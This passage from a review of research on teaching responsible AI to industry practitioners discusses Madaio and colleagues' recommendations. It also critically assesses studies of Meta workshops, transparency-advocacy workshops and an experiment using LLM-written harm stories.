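Assessment would have to change too. Educators said that multiple-choice questions and self-checking code exercises scale well. Reflective writing, presentations and group discussions suit social questions better, but many educators were unsure how to use them, partly because they or their learners had trained in computer science. One worried that "there's no right answer". Madaio and colleagues reply that other fields, such as the humanities, have long had to design assessments for such questions.

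That addresses the concern about right answers but not the one about scale. If a company trained 5,000 employees and a teacher spent ten minutes on each essay, marking would take more than 800 hours. The researchers accept that suitable forms of assessment need more work.

### Learning from colleagues and online communities

Expertise is often spread around a company, so Madaio and colleagues recommend that employers set up mentoring programmes, support conversations between peers and foster communities of practice. These should cost less than a large teaching staff, and they suit the way many practitioners already learn.

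The researchers also raise a serious objection to this advice. Studies of corporate safety cultures have found that making workers responsible for changing a culture is risky, because organisational pressures may discourage them from reporting harms that threaten the business model. Suppose a mentor teaches an engineer to recognise that a loan product traps people in debt. The engineer still has to tell a manager that a profitable product should change, and mentoring does not make that any safer. Madaio and colleagues propose no specific protection for such workers, although the advice seems to need one.

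Many people who build on pre-trained models don't have an employer who offers them a course. To reach them, Madaio and colleagues consider adding learning material to fairness toolkits, or to online communities such as Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, and Hugging Face, where people share models. Deng and colleagues found several studies that recommend something similar, such as toolkits that explain what each metric captures and when it is appropriate. The material would reach people while they are working, but Madaio and colleagues worry that it would take on the technical emphasis of the toolkits and communities. For instance, a leaderboard that ranks models by a fairness score could easily lead people to think that the score is what matters.

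### Challenging the status of technical knowledge

The most ambitious recommendation is about which kinds of knowledge the AI field respects. Madaio and colleagues argue that newcomers also learn from training what their profession expects them to know. If courses present fairness only as something to optimise, engineers may conclude that critical reflection is not part of their job.

Madaio and colleagues draw partly on Philip Agre, who had worked in AI and called for a "critical technical practice", in which people who build AI also question the assumptions behind their technical work. For example, an engineer training a bank's loan model would also ask why the bank treats past repayment as a measure of who deserves credit, rather than leave that question to an ethics team. The researchers ask why, decades after such calls, the field still teaches newcomers mainly technical values.

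The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire proposed problem-posing education, which begins with problems in the learners' own situation. Madaio and colleagues contrast it with teaching everyone a single approved set of concepts. A teacher at the bank might ask staff why it has so few repayment records for one group, who made the decisions that led to this, and what they could do about it. Some staff would probably find this uncomfortable, but the researchers think discomfort can help people learn. They also cite Malik and Malik, who use Freire's work to argue that technologists should form learning communities and help one another think critically about technology.

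Madaio and colleagues concede that such teaching "may not fit neatly" within companies, and say they have no easy answers. This is a considerable problem for a study of learning at work, because a bank, for example, is unlikely to pay for a course that might lead its staff to conclude that it should stop selling one of its loans. The recommendation is also their least specific, as they do not describe a lesson or say who might host one.

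They also see two ways their paper could do harm. Readers might take its focus on the workplace as a reason to spend less on university ethics courses, though the researchers do not want that. They may also reinforce the division between social and technical work by writing so much about it.

### Tests of similar ideas

Researchers have tried some of these ideas separately. Stoyanovich, de Paula and colleagues (2024), in *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners*, report on workshops at Meta. Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Making Transparency Advocates*, describe two workshops they ran through New York University. The experiment in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* used stories about harm to engage practitioners, most of whom were not already committed to responsible AI.

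| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoyanovich and colleagues | 38 in the first survey, 16 in both | Self-rated understanding and motivation | None |
| Bell and Stoyanovich | 27, of whom 15 answered both surveys and 7 gave interviews | Self-rated understanding, willingness to advocate, reported actions | None |
| *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* | 29 | Time spent, harms identified, signs of reflection | People shown ordinary stories |

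None of these evaluates the full programme that Madaio and colleagues recommend, and the Meta workshops ended a year before their study appeared. The measures mostly cover what people thought or did during the session or soon after. None of the researchers checked whether the participants' products became less harmful. Controlled experiments are rare in this field. Deng and colleagues found only two among their 161 studies.

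### Case studies at Meta

A team from New York University's Center for Responsible AI worked with Meta's responsible AI staff from autumn 2021 to spring 2023. They began with a pilot of four one-hour sessions, built mainly around presentations. About 20 people came to the first, but many had dropped out by the last. Participants enjoyed the discussions most and asked for more case studies related to their work. Meta suggested holding fewer sessions, so that fewer people would drop out and the course would take less staff time.

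The revised workshop had two sessions of two hours each, and participants spent half the time working through cases in small groups with a moderator. Stoyanovich and colleagues ran it twice, for a mix of engineers, designers, project managers, legal and policy advisers, and content specialists.

The first case was about software that decides who sees housing advertisements. Groups listed the people it affects, then the benefits and harms for each, and looked for conflicts between them. Some groups received a handout that presented the system favourably, and others received a critical one. In the second session, participants discussed the automatic removal of toxic comments. They noticed, for example, that a strict filter protects some users but makes others feel censored. They then wrote their own cases, on subjects such as insurance claims and self-driving cars.

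The 16 people who answered both surveys rated their understanding at 4.84 on average before the workshop and 6.94 after it. All respondents said the case studies had helped them and they were motivated to apply what they had learned. This is encouraging, but those 16 are fewer than half of the 38 who answered the first survey, and only just over half of the participants returned for the second session. The 38 began with an average of 4.88, so the 16 did not start out more confident in their knowledge than the rest. They may still have liked the workshop more than the people who left.

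Self-ratings are also a weak measure of learning, since people can feel they understand a subject better without being able to do anything new. The group work provides some better evidence. Stoyanovich and colleagues report that by the end, participants used the vocabulary of responsible AI more often and started discussing conflicts between people's interests sooner. However, moderators from the teaching team helped them, and there was no comparison group.

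The workshop also covered only part of what Madaio and colleagues recommend. Because participants had such different jobs, it did not go into the technical side, although some wanted it to. Participants ran short of time to consider ways to reduce harm. The workshop therefore supports using case studies to discuss social questions, but it did not test whether people can learn about those questions and the mathematics together.

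The project faced some of the pressures that educators had described in the 2024 interviews. Meta reorganised several times, and responsibility for the workshops passed from team to team. The academics also lacked full access to information about Meta's products, so they chose cases close to its business that had enough public documentation. Participants had asked for cases relevant to their own work, which an outside teacher will often struggle to provide without the company's help.

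### Practising an argument

Bell and Stoyanovich's two workshops covered algorithmic transparency, which includes telling people when an organisation is using an algorithm and explaining how it works. Fifteen people from news and media attended one online, and 12 who worked at or with technology startups attended the other in person. Each workshop lasted two hours and used examples from the participants' industry.

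In the main exercise, participants played managers at a fictional company that had started using AI to moderate content. Half argued for telling users about it and half argued against. The workshop also covered common objections to transparency, such as cost, and how to answer them. Many of the practitioners in the 2024 study wanted similar practice for difficult conversations at work.

Among the 15 people who answered both surveys, average self-rated understanding rose from 5.00 to 7.79 out of 10. Their willingness to advocate for transparency at work rose from 4.14 to 4.71 out of 5. With a starting average of 4.14, many participants were probably already keen, as one might expect at an optional workshop. One told the researchers, "I always would've advocated for transparency anyway", but said the workshop had made them aware of useful resources.

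The interviews, held in the following days, are more informative because people described things they had done. One person had talked to colleagues about transparency about five times, having almost never done so before. The same person had asked at a company-wide meeting on AI strategy whether the company should disclose its use of AI. The room "got really quiet", but the participant thought the subject was now "definitely on the agenda". Another, who managed a team of developers, had started using the workshop's method for identifying the people a system affects. In their summary, Bell and Stoyanovich say that four people took action, but they identify only three in their results.

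These actions are small and self-reported, but they are closer to a change in practice than a survey score is. The interviews also suggest that the employer matters a great deal. Journalists often saw openness as part of their job, while a startup founder said that transparency had come up "not once" with investors, lawyers or users. People at startups were more likely to have the technical knowledge to act, but they had little time or money for it, and a better workshop would not change that.

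### Stories for people who are not interested

Most people at an optional workshop have some interest in the subject. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* set out to study people who don't. It draws on about 22 hours of observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation in 2023, and on interviews with two members of its governance team and three data scientists. The governance team had produced templates and training modules, and coached people in using them.

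The data scientists mostly ignored all this. One skipped the fairness sections of a template and filled in only the part on data sources, which helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about a project, one data scientist answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage had led people to think responsible AI was only about race and gender, and so to overlook risks such as privacy and safety.

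This study covered one organisation, and the researchers could take notes but not record. Its findings are still a problem for the 2024 recommendations, because the people studied had materials and willing teachers but saw no reason to use them. Madaio and colleagues mostly heard from people who already cared about responsible AI.

The researchers then built a tool that uses a language model to write stories about harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. It looks for people the practitioner might overlook, and selects stories that are surprising, concrete and severe. In one example, a company's maintenance software puts off repairing the accessible lift because hardly anybody uses it. The lift breaks down, and the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

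For the experiment, the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant completed two tasks, both of which involved looking for possible harms in one of their own projects. Participants saw no stories during the first task. In the second, some saw two of these vivid stories and others saw two ordinary ones of similar length, which the model had written from a single simple prompt.

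| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first task, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on second task, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms identified in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who saw vivid stories therefore spent about twice as long on the second task as those who saw ordinary ones. The researchers report a tenfold difference in their introduction, but that does not match these averages. Doubling is still a large effect for two short stories, and it remained statistically significant after they allowed for experience and prior interest in responsible AI.

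Every participant did the task without stories first, so some of the improvement between tasks could come from practice. This matters less for the comparison between vivid and ordinary stories, since both groups had the same practice. But time is an imperfect measure of effort, because people also slow down when they are confused. Participants also thought aloud in front of a researcher, which may have made them more careful than they would be alone at their desks.

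The participant whose mind changed most clearly worked on code generation and did not believe in responsible AI. They said that racial bias in predicting reoffending, a well-known example, "has nothing to do with code generation", and they spent two minutes on the first task without listing any harms. They found the stories implausible at first, but then recognised that their system could work worse on code written by people who do not use English. By contrast, one person who saw ordinary stories asked, "So can I just copy and paste it". The five participants who already promoted responsible AI responded similarly to both kinds of story.

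Vivid stories could also mislead people. The tool favours severe outcomes, and the researchers found that some of its stories were too dramatic to seem relevant. Counting categories of harm does not show whether practitioners found the most likely or most important ones. For example, a team could focus on a dramatic accident and miss a small but persistent unfairness in who gets a loan.

Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had seen vivid stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking labels more strictly and adding safety filters. Of the three who had seen ordinary stories, one had changed nothing and the other two mostly described intentions. People who had acted on the session were probably more likely to reply, and nobody inspected the products.
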